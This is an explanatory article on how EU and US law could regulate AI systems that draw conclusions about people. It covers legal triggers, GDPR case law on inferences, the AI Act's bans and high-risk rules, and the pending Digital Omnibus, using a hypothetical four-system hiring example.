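# Regulating AI by what it infers about people: inference, technique and capability as legal triggers

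## What are the possible triggers for regulating AI that judges people?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to judge people, for example to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, how likely a patient is to fall ill, or whether an applicant suits a job. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to attach duties and bans to such software where it counts as artificial intelligence (AI). Each of these rules needs a trigger, which is the fact that brings a system or an activity under the rule, such as a car's speed in the case of a speed limit. For AI that judges people, the trigger can be the conclusion the system reaches about someone, the method behind it, the kind of data that go in, how capable the system is, or what the organisation does with the result.

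Legal scholars treat the choice of trigger as part of a law's scope. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes what a law regulates (its material scope) from whom it binds, where it applies and when it takes effect. Schuett argues that the term "AI" is a poor way to define the material scope, because it covers both game-playing programs and tools that diagnose eye disease, whose risks have little in common. A law could instead refer to how developers make a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. Schuett also argues that any legal definition should, among other things, cover neither too many cases nor too few and be practicable, meaning that the people who apply it can do so with the information they typically have.

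Schuett's list does not include the conclusion drawn about a person, or the kind of data behind it, as separate triggers. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, bases a whole proposal on the difference between those two. Adding them to the list gives five kinds of trigger.

### Five kinds of trigger

An inference-based trigger depends on what someone concludes or predicts about a person. Colorado has one for "sensitive data inferences", according to Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company might deduce from a phone's location signals that its owner visited a mosque, and from that deduce the owner's religion. The conclusion about religion triggers the rule, and the company must delete that conclusion within hours unless the owner has explicitly consented.

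A technique-based trigger depends on the method used. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, has one, since most of its rules apply only to an "AI system". Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), software meets that definition only if its builders used machine learning, in which software learns from data, or approaches that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. Software that only executes rules written by people does not qualify. The definition also includes other conditions, so this trigger depends only partly on technique. A purer example is the Act's ban on AI systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies regardless of what the database later reveals about anyone.

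A source-based trigger depends on the kind of input data. California protects "neural data", and Horiuchi notes that the state's definition covers data from measuring the nervous system and expressly excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. The definition therefore covers a company that reads a person's mood from a headband, but not one that reaches the same conclusion from the person's emails.

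A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do, or on a measurable proxy for it. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "high-impact capabilities". Its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act also uses the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model.

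A use-based trigger depends on the purpose or decision that a system serves. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses, including recruitment, that make a system "high-risk". Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Those duties are not yet in force because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for the Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

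Real rules often combine these triggers. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, so the ban depends on both what a system infers and where it is used. Schuett favours such combinations because each added condition can narrow a rule to the cases that carry the risk.

### Three senses of "inference"

Privacy lawyers, the drafters of the AI Act and engineers each use the word "inference" to mean something different.

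For privacy lawyers it is a conclusion about an identifiable person that goes beyond what the person disclosed. Paul Ohm, in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences* (2021), on the legal review site Jotwell, recalls the best-known example. The American retailer Target could predict its customers' pregnancies and delivery dates from changes in their shopping habits. The customers had disclosed their purchases and nothing else. A conclusion of this sort need not be true to count, and a customer whom Target wrongly took to be pregnant was the subject of an inference all the same. (EU law has a neighbouring term, profiling, for the automated use of personal data to evaluate people.)

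The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and this inference need not be about people. The European Commission interprets the phrase as covering how the system is built as well as how it is used. Its guidelines give the example of a spam filter. Developers train it on emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the software uses these examples to derive a way of sorting new ones.

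A program can infer in one of these two senses without inferring in the other. A program that groups chemical compounds to find new drugs, another of the Commission's examples, infers in the Act's sense but draws no conclusions about people. Conversely, a recruiter might write a short script that marks as "unstable" every applicant who left two jobs within a year. The script produces a damaging conclusion about people, but it would probably not be an AI system under the Act because it only executes a rule that a person wrote.

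Finally, engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model, as opposed to training it. In this sense, a chatbot performs inference every time it answers, even when it translates a recipe, and a company's "inference costs" are what it pays to run its models. The lawyers' sense is the relevant one for regulating AI that judges people.

### One employer, four systems

Horiuchi begins with an employer who receives a score that classes an applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version of the case, the score comes from neural signals that a wearable device recorded, and in the other it comes from the applicant's writing and online posts. The accuracy, the recipient and the hiring decision are the same in both, yet a law on neural data may apply only to the first. Because this comparison changes only the data, showing how the other triggers work requires changing the method and the form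 of the output as well.

So take an employer who wants to know whether applicants are emotionally stable. Psychologists treat emotional stability as a personality trait, a lasting tendency to stay calm under strain, which is different from an emotion that someone feels at a given moment. The employer uses one of four systems:

- System (a) is a classifier of facial expressions. Applicants answer interview questions on video, software trained on labelled clips assigns their expressions to categories, and the categories feed into a stability score.
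- System (b) is a regression on questionnaire answers. Applicants rate statements such as "I worry about small things" from 1 to 5. The software multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results: score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the answers and the w's are weights that a statistician fitted to data on past employees.
- System (c) is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The employer gives it each cover letter together with a written instruction, or prompt, to rate the writer's emotional stability from 1 to 10.
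- System (d) is an agent. The employer asks it for a shortlist. It opens the applications, looks up further information, keeps notes and returns a ranking with brief reasons about skills and experience. Neither the employer's request nor the agent's output mentions emotional stability.

An employer can act on what any of these systems infers even if the inference is wrong. Horiuchi cites a study by Peters and Matz in which two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, estimated personality traits from people's archived Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of .29 with what people reported about themselves. That accounts for about 8% of the variation between people (.29 squared), so estimates this weak would misjudge many applicants. The figure is only a rough guide to system (c), because newer models may do better and cover letters differ from Facebook posts.

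### Models, agents and activations

Systems (a) and (b) each do one job, while (c) and (d) run on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, attributes this breadth to training on large, varied datasets. The same model may score cover letters for one customer and draft contracts for another. The employer's prompt turned the model into a test of emotional stability, which its developer never set out to make.

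An agent is a system built on such a model that plans and takes actions with limited human oversight. Typically, the model produces a next step, such as a web search or a request to open a file, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the task is done. Many agents also store notes about their users or their work between sessions. In system (d), the ranking may come after dozens of steps, and a remark about an applicant that entered the notes early on can still affect it.

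The model contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, called neurons, with connections of different strengths, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay fixed, so every applicant's letter is processed with the same weights. As the model processes a letter, each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers. These intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from letter to letter.

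Activations carry information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. These patterns form during training, without a programmer specifying them. In a language model, similar patterns can correspond to a text's topic, its tone, or something about the person who wrote it. The patterns are unlabeled, and customers who use the model through a company's website don't see them. Researchers can record them in open-weight models, whose developers release the weights for download.

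### Encoded, used, stated

A conclusion about a person can therefore be present in a model at three stages. It is encoded if an observer can read it from the model's activations, often with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute from those activations. It is used if it changes the output, and stated if it appears in the output.

Suppose an applicant's letter to the employer with system (d) describes a six-month gap in employment as "a difficult time". If a probe for emotional stability returns "low" on the activations for this letter, the agent has encoded the inference that the applicant has low emotional stability. If the agent ranks the applicant ninth but would have ranked them fourth without that inference, it has used the inference. If its reasons include the phrase "may struggle under pressure", it has also stated the inference.

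None of these guarantees the next. A model can encode information that doesn't affect its answer, such as whether the letter uses British or American spelling. An agent could also state an inference it hadn't used, for example by adding a comment about someone's temperament to a ranking based only on work experience.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) separately measured how several open-weight models internally represent a user's competence and what they output. Gender, race and socioeconomic status influenced the internal representation even where output tests found no difference between groups. Deliberately altering that representation changed the models' behaviour, including in a hiring task. So an association that output tests had missed could still affect a decision. The study examined competence, and does not show that models encode emotional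 stability in the same way.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) examines how models use demographic attributes in hiring decisions. It uses generated candidate profiles with fully quantified qualifications to measure how much weight each model gave to qualifications and to demographics. The models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The profiles stated these attributes outright, so the models did not need to infer them, and the results are evidence only about how models use them.

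System (d) is the hard case because only its ranking is visible. With the other three systems, the employer asks for a stability score and gets one, and a regulator can demand to see it. The agent's ranking could have come about in several ways. The model may have encoded nothing about the applicant's stability, encoded it without using it, or encoded it and used it. Or it may have marked down the employment gap itself, which then served as a proxy, a feature that correlates with an attribute and can stand in for it. The applicant sees the same rejection in each case. The employer never asked about stability and may not know which of these happened. The agent's stated reasons may not settle the question, because they are also output and can be incomplete.

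A carefully drafted definition does not remove the difficulty. Horiuchi's proposed trigger covers any representation of a person that is "operationally treated as evidence" about a mental characteristic, whatever the provider calls it, but a general technical capability to produce such a representation is not enough. Whether the trigger covers system (d) therefore depends on what the activations contributed to the ranking. Employers and regulators typically have far less information than that, which counts against the trigger under Schuett's requirement of practicability.

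## When does the law treat an inference as information about a person?

The applicant whom system (d) ranked ninth might ask the employer what the system concluded about them. In the European Union, their right to an answer depends on whether that conclusion is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People can ask for a copy of their personal data and have errors corrected, and an organisation needs a legal ground to process it. The definition does not mention inferences, so the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has had to decide case by case which inferences count as personal data.

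### Profiling and automated decisions

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as any form of automated processing that consists of "the use of personal data to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone. Its examples include analysing or predicting a person's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour and movements.

"Any form" covers every technique, so the weighted sum in system (b) and the language model's rating in system (c) are both profiling. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national privacy regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), advised that profiling can involve some human input. The data must be personal, so a forecast of staff turnover made from anonymous statistics is not profiling.

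"To evaluate" is harder to apply. The Working Party took it to mean an assessment or judgement about a person, so a shop that sorts its customers by age is profiling if it does so to predict what each will buy, but not if it does so only to count them. The AI Act uses the whole definition of profiling in one of its clauses on high-risk systems.

Under the GDPR, profiling is lawful if the organisation has a legal ground for it, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and in many cases the person may object. Article 22 adds a stricter rule for decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is recruitment without any human intervention. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises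 them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

Article 4(4) is therefore an inference-based trigger, while Article 22 depends on how an organisation reaches a decision and how much the decision matters. If a recruiter seriously reviews every ranking from system (d), Article 22 does not apply, even though the system has evaluated the applicants in the same way.

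### Opinions and assessments

The Court first considered assessments of people in *YS and Others* (2014, joined cases C-141/12 and C-372/12). Three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands each asked to see the internal document in which an official explained the proposed decision to a superior. The document contained facts about the applicant and a legal analysis. The Court held that the facts were personal data but that the analysis as such was not. The right of access lets people check whether data about them are accurate, and an applicant cannot check a legal argument this way. An applicant who thinks the argument is wrong can appeal against the decision.

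*Nowak* (2017, C-434/16) makes it difficult for an employer to argue that a stability score is also "analysis". Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, asked for his marked script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. "Any information" includes opinions and assessments, provided they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. The examiner's comments met all three tests because they expressed a view of Nowak's performance, were meant to evaluate it and could affect his career.

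The Court did not overrule *YS*. The two judgments are consistent if one distinguishes an assessment of a person from an analysis of what a legal rule requires. An inference about emotional stability is clearly an assessment of a person, so it falls under *Nowak*. It is less clear when someone could have such an inference corrected. The Court noted that candidates cannot use the right of correction to improve their exam answers afterwards, because accuracy depends on what the data are for, and a script records what the candidate knew on the day. The inaccuracy of a prediction is harder to establish, because a borrower with a 30% estimated risk of default who repays in full has not shown that the estimate was wrong.

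### Sensitive facts that someone could deduce

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data concerning health or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Three judgments extended this protection to unstated facts that could be inferred from other data.

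*OT* (2022, C-184/20) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The head of a publicly funded organisation had refused to file a declaration of private interests, parts of which the state's ethics commission would have published online. The declaration would have included the name of the person's spouse or partner, which is not sensitive in itself but could let readers deduce the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that allows such a deduction counts as processing special categories of personal data.

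*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023, C-252/21) applied the same idea to online tracking. Germany's competition authority had barred Meta from combining Facebook accounts with data from other websites and apps without users' consent. Some of those sites, such as gay dating sites and political parties' pages, concern sensitive matters. The Court held that Article 9 applies if linking a visit to an account can reveal information in a special category, regardless of whether the information is correct or Meta set out to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

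Data can count as health data even when the inference about a person's health is uncertain. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024, C-21/23), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because the pharmacist had not obtained customers' explicit consent to process health data. Customers had entered their names, delivery addresses and orders. Someone who buys a cold remedy may be ill, or may be shopping for a relative or stocking a cupboard. The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before judgment, had thought conclusions from such orders too hypothetical to count. The Court held that the orders were health data even if the medicines were meant for the customer only with a certain degree of probability.

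The Court set no minimum probability, and it did not require in any of the three cases that anyone had actually made the deduction. Article 9 therefore depends on what the data could reveal, which makes it broader than a rule on inferences that a company draws. But it covers only the categories it lists, and personality traits are not among them, so a score for emotional stability is ordinary personal data unless it amounts to a conclusion about mental health.

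### Scores as decisions, and the duty to explain them

Companies often buy inferences from a specialist and make the decision themselves. *SCHUFA Holding* (2023, C-634/21) concerned this arrangement. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score estimating how likely the person was to repay. When the person asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decisions.

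The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency would escape the rule because it does not decide whether to enter into the contract, and the lender could not explain the score because it does not know how it was calculated. A company that sells stability scores to employers may therefore be making Article 22 decisions if recruiters almost always reject low scorers. The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be.

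*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22) concerned what people can learn about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. The explanation could, for example, show how far different data about the person would have changed the result. If a company objects that the details are trade secrets, it must submit them to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

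An employer could do this exactly for system (b). If an applicant had answered 2 instead of 4 to the third statement, the score would have changed by −2w₃, where w₃ is the weight on that answer. System (d) has no such formula. The employer could change the letter and run the agent again, but a different ranking would not by itself show what the agent had inferred from the original letter.

### California lists inferences in the statute

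California reached a similar result by legislation. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include any inferences drawn from other listed information "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile may reflect traits such as the person's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour, intelligence or aptitudes. A stability score fits this description well, and since 2023 the Act has covered job applicants as well as customers.

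The statute left unclear which rights people had over inferences about them. Holder (2020) pointed out in *What We Don't Know They Know* that some rights covered only information a business had collected from the consumer, which by definition excludes inferences. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, addressed part of this problem in a formal opinion, which concluded that the right to know what a business holds about you extends to inferences the business generated internally. For the right to apply, the business must have drawn the inference from information of a kind the statute lists and used the inference to create a profile. The underlying facts can come from the consumer, a data broker or a public record.

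The second condition excludes harmless deductions. Bonta's example was a business that works out a customer's full nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel, which involves an inference but no profiling. The opinion also said that a business need not disclose an algorithm that is a trade secret, but must normally disclose the inference itself. Courts give such opinions weight but are not bound by them. Holder's concern remains valid for deletion, because the right to deletion still covers only information collected from the consumer.

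California's rule on inferences applies only when someone has drawn an inference and put it into a profile, whereas under Article 9 of the GDPR the Court of Justice asks only what the data could reveal. But California's rule covers any characteristic, including the personality traits that Article 9 omits.

### Attributes that a model encodes but never states

All these rules developed around things a person can read, such as a name, an order or a score, but in system (d) the agent's conclusion about an applicant may exist only in its activations.

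The letter is personal data, so the employer needs a legal ground for giving it to a model. Ranking applicants evaluates their expected performance at work, so system (d) profiles them whatever it encodes about their temperament. It remains uncertain whether "low emotional stability" is a further item of personal data, which the applicant could ask to see, and whether Article 9 would apply if the encoded attribute were an illness or a religion.

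The closest official guidance is the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which covers a model's weights and the people whose data were used to train it. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in a discussion paper that a language model stores fragments of words and the relations between them, but no information about individuals. The EDPB took a stricter view that December, reasoning that information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract those data directly from the model or that queries would reveal them. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

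A broad reading extends this reasoning to activations. The case for activations is stronger than for weights in one way, because the model computes them from the letter of one identified applicant. *Nowak* covers information of any kind, and the judgment does not require that a human can read it unaided. On this reading, activations contain the information if a probe can recover the attribute from them. The controller's lack of interest in the attribute would be no defence under Article 9, since *Meta* made the company's aim irrelevant. *Algorithms that Remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) had already suggested, on similar grounds, that some models could themselves be personal data because attackers can recover training data from them.

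On a narrow reading, activations are a step in a calculation, and an attribute becomes information about the applicant only when someone decodes it or the system acts on it. An employer who uses the model through a provider's website has no practical way to decode the activations. The purpose of access in *YS* was to let people check their data for accuracy, and the applicant could not do that with a list of several thousand numbers. The EDPB's opinion gives the broad reading limited support, because it expressly left profiling and special categories aside.

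The narrow reading also keeps Article 9 from applying merely because a language model encodes hints of age, sex or ethnicity, which it may do with almost any text. Otherwise, a service that translates letters might need explicit consent from everyone mentioned in them. Purtova warned in 2018 that the concept of personal data was becoming so broad that data protection would turn into "the law of everything", and treating activations as personal data would broaden it further.

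For profiling, the dispute concerns the words "use of personal data to evaluate". A model that encodes a writer's sex while translating a letter has not evaluated anyone in any ordinary sense. But suppose a chatbot gives simpler answers to users it has encoded as poorly educated. This is profiling if "to evaluate" describes what the system does, but it may not be if the phrase describes what the company wants the system to do, because the company only asked for helpful answers. *Meta* does not settle the point, because the Court's comments there about a company's aim concerned Article 9, not the definition of profiling.

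Recent scholarship tends to look for a dividing line somewhere between encoding and output. Horiuchi, for example, requires that a representation be "operationally treated as evidence". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) treats "inferred", "generated" and "acted upon" as different states of information, each raising its own questions about accuracy and legal basis.

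The case for legal protection is strongest when the attribute changes the output. The attribute then affects the person, which is one of the three ways information can relate to someone under *Nowak*. It is also part of the procedure "actually applied", which *Dun & Bradstreet* requires a company to explain. If an attribute is encoded but doesn't affect the output, the narrow reading seems better, at least until someone extracts it. California law applies slightly earlier. A 2024 amendment provides that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it, so a conclusion that a model would output if asked may count as personal information before anyone asks.

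### The attempt to narrow the GDPR

The European Commission has tried to narrow several of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that it published on 19 November 2025. A draft leaked earlier that month would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly" reveal a sensitive characteristic. Under that wording, a partner's name or an order for medicine would probably have lost the protection that *OT* and *Lindenapotheke* gave it. The Commission dropped this limit before publication but kept other changes that matter for inferences. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the wording of those changes.

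Under one proposed change to the definition of personal data, information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if somebody else could identify them. An advertising company that stores profiles under random codes could then argue that the GDPR does not cover an inference in one of them that the person is pregnant. The Court had already accepted a version of this relative approach in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about pseudonymised data. In such data, codes replace names and someone else keeps the key.

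The Commission also reworded Article 22. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which the Court in *SCHUFA* read as a prohibition with exceptions. The new text would state that such decisions are allowed under the same three conditions. It would also loosen the contract condition by letting an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even where a human could have made it. A lender would therefore have a stronger argument for fully automating its loan decisions, even if it could easily employ loan officers to make them.

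A new exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remain in training sets or models even though the developer does not need them. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and remove what they find. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to prevent the data from shaping outputs or reaching third parties. The exception would not help an employer who wants to know about applicants' health, because it excludes sensitive data that are necessary for the purpose.

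The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, responded in a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the IAPP, they objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also opposed giving the Commission the power to decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because the Commission could then change the scope of the law.

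National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, shared some of these concerns. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop both the new definition and the changes to Article 22. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, also narrowed the AI exception to "incidental and residual" sensitive data. The exception would not cover data that arrive in prompts while a system is in use, such as when an employer pastes a cover letter into system (c).

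The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Accounts differ on what the position does to the definition of personal data. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) says the Council kept the existing definition, whereas *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a relative one. The difference comes largely from a new article on pseudonymisation. According to an explanatory note by the Council of the EU on an earlier version, the basic definition would stay, but text on how to tell whether a person is identifiable would move from the preamble into the binding part of the law, and the EDPB would issue an opinion on pseudonymisation. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus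 Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had criticised the Council's approach for giving more power to the regulators whose broad interpretations had, in its view, made reform necessary.

White's summary of the October position lists no change to Article 22, which suggests that the Council still wants to leave it alone. The main dispute is now over the legal ground for using personal data in AI. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that a new Article 88bis would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they process data "in the context of AI". That could help a company that runs a model on people's data as well as one that trains it. The group also argues that the safeguards mentioned in the article already apply to all processing. The May draft still allowed a person's rights to override the company's interest, so the article's effect depends on how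 strong a presumption the final wording creates. Even on noyb's reading, a legal ground for processing would not by itself satisfy the separate conditions in Articles 9 and 22.

The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, Rijo reports. In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the political camps as still far apart. EU leaders had asked for agreement on the package by the end of 2026, but Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. For now, the existing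 text of the GDPR applies, along with the Court's broad reading of it.

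## Which rules restrict particular inferences or predictions?

Under the GDPR, an organisation may infer almost anything about a person if it has a legal ground and, for sensitive matters, an Article 9 exception. A smaller group of rules bans or attaches duties to particular inferences, such as those about a courier's trade union membership or a resident's risk of committing a crime. Most of these rules have further conditions, which often determine whether they cover a given system.

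### Three bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, whatever safeguards a company offers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, eight of which took effect in February 2025. This section covers the bans on social scoring, crime prediction and biometric categorisation. The ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools also depends on a conclusion about a person, but it covers only inferences from biometric data, which raises separate questions. The bans apply to companies that supply such systems and organisations that use them. Fines can reach €35 million or, for larger companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

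The social-scoring ban covers AI systems that use data from any source to evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred or predicted ones. Scoring breaches the ban only if it leads to worse treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission gives the example of a life insurer that obtains unrelated spending data from a bank and uses AI to raise premiums or refuse contracts. A lender that looks at how someone repaid earlier loans stays within one context, so it breaches the ban only if its response is unjustified or disproportionate.

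The employer's questionnaire in system (b) also stays within one context, because applicants answered it to get the job. System (d) comes closer to the ban. If the agent finds several years of posts about an applicant's divorce and ranks the applicant lower because of them, the employer has let data about someone's private life affect a decision about work. But a regulator would have to show that the posts changed the ranking.

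The ban on crime prediction covers AI that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a criminal offence solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough to judge someone by. The ban's wording is not limited to the police. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police therefore may not use software to pick out likely burglars from a list of residents, but they may use it to help assess a suspect whom a witness saw at the scene. Software that predicts which streets will have burglaries is normally outside the ban, because it does not make predictions about a particular person.

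A police risk score that combines someone's profile with facts about earlier offences arguably does not rest "solely" on profiling. Annex III lists systems of this kind as high-risk, so police could use them if the supplier and the police force meet the Act's requirements.

The ban on biometric categorisation is the most specific about which inferences it covers. It applies to systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face or voice, to sort people individually by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It covers shops and streets as well as workplaces, even if no decision about the person follows. One exception lets developers label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for example to check that a set of training photographs includes enough people of each ethnicity. Another covers categorising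 biometric data in law enforcement.

Health, disability, age and sex are not on the list, although Annex III makes biometric sorting by other sensitive or protected attributes high-risk. A larger gap exists because the ban covers only biometric data. An employer would breach the ban by using the cameras in system (a) to guess applicants' sexual orientation, but not by using system (c) to guess it from cover letters, though the GDPR and anti-discrimination law would still apply to that use.

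### When profiling keeps a system high-risk

The AI Act also uses inference to decide which systems are high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, may exempt some systems on the Annex III list because they only do minor tasks. They lose this option if the system profiles people. Both rules are in Article 6(3), and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, explain how to apply them. The assessment has four steps:

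1. The provider checks whether the system's intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. If it is not, profiling does not make the system high-risk under this part of the Act. A music service that predicts what its listeners will like is profiling them, but Annex III does not list music recommendation. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose, so it makes no difference at this step.
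2. If the use is listed, the provider looks for one of four grounds for exemption. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the matter, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.
3. The provider checks for profiling in the GDPR's sense. If the system's objective is to evaluate something about a person from personal data, the system is high-risk even if its task is minor.
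4. If the system does not profile anyone, the provider documents its reasoning before putting the system on the market and registers the system in an EU database.

A system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can avoid being classified as high-risk, even though it processes applicants' personal data and operates in education, an area listed in Annex III. It only reads the grade named on each form and puts the form in the matching folder, without judging whether the applicant is suitable. The European Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task.

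The same guidelines describe a recruitment tool that compares current hiring decisions with earlier ones to find departures from company policy. This could qualify for the exemption as detecting patterns in past decisions, but the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, which rules out the exemption even though the people profiled are not the applicants. A similar tool for a benefits office can be exempt if it looks for inconsistencies in completed eligibility checks without assessing the staff who carried them out.

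The guidelines also limit what providers can gain by dividing up a system. Providers must assess components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone, including when the components are agents that coordinate through linked actions. For example, an agent that extracts qualifications from CVs and feeds them to another agent that ranks the applicants is part of a recruitment system, even though it might look like a clerical tool on its own.

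System (d) is therefore high-risk, because recruitment is on the list and ranking applicants is profiling. A regulator can establish this without examining the model. Systems (a) and (c) are high-risk for the same reason, and so is (b) if it counts as an AI system.

An agent whose job is not to evaluate anyone is harder to classify. Suppose an employer uses an agent only to schedule interviews, and the agent gives better times to applicants it has encoded as stable. The Act refers to a system that "performs profiling", which could cover this agent. But the draft guidelines tell providers to ask whether the system "is intended to be used to evaluate" people, and this one may not be. This suggests that the company's purpose counts, rather than the agent's. The agent may still be denied an exemption on other grounds if the interview times materially influence who gets the job.

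Nannini (2025) argues in *From Categorical to Contextual* that the third step turns a test of risk into a yes-or-no classification because it leaves no room to weigh how much harm a system could do.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act without changing the three bans or the profiling clause. They added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, covering AI that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both bans depend on what a system produces, whether or not it infers anything about a person.

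The amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated that month. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly bought the EU time.

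The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool bought in 2026 without ever being subject to the new duties. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

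Other amendments affect how companies and regulators check these systems. The provider of an exempt system must still register it, but the entry no longer has to summarise why the provider considers it exempt. Employers and other users of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of these systems could do so. If a company develops a general-purpose model and also sells a hiring tool based on it, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will supervise the company.

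### Workers on digital platforms

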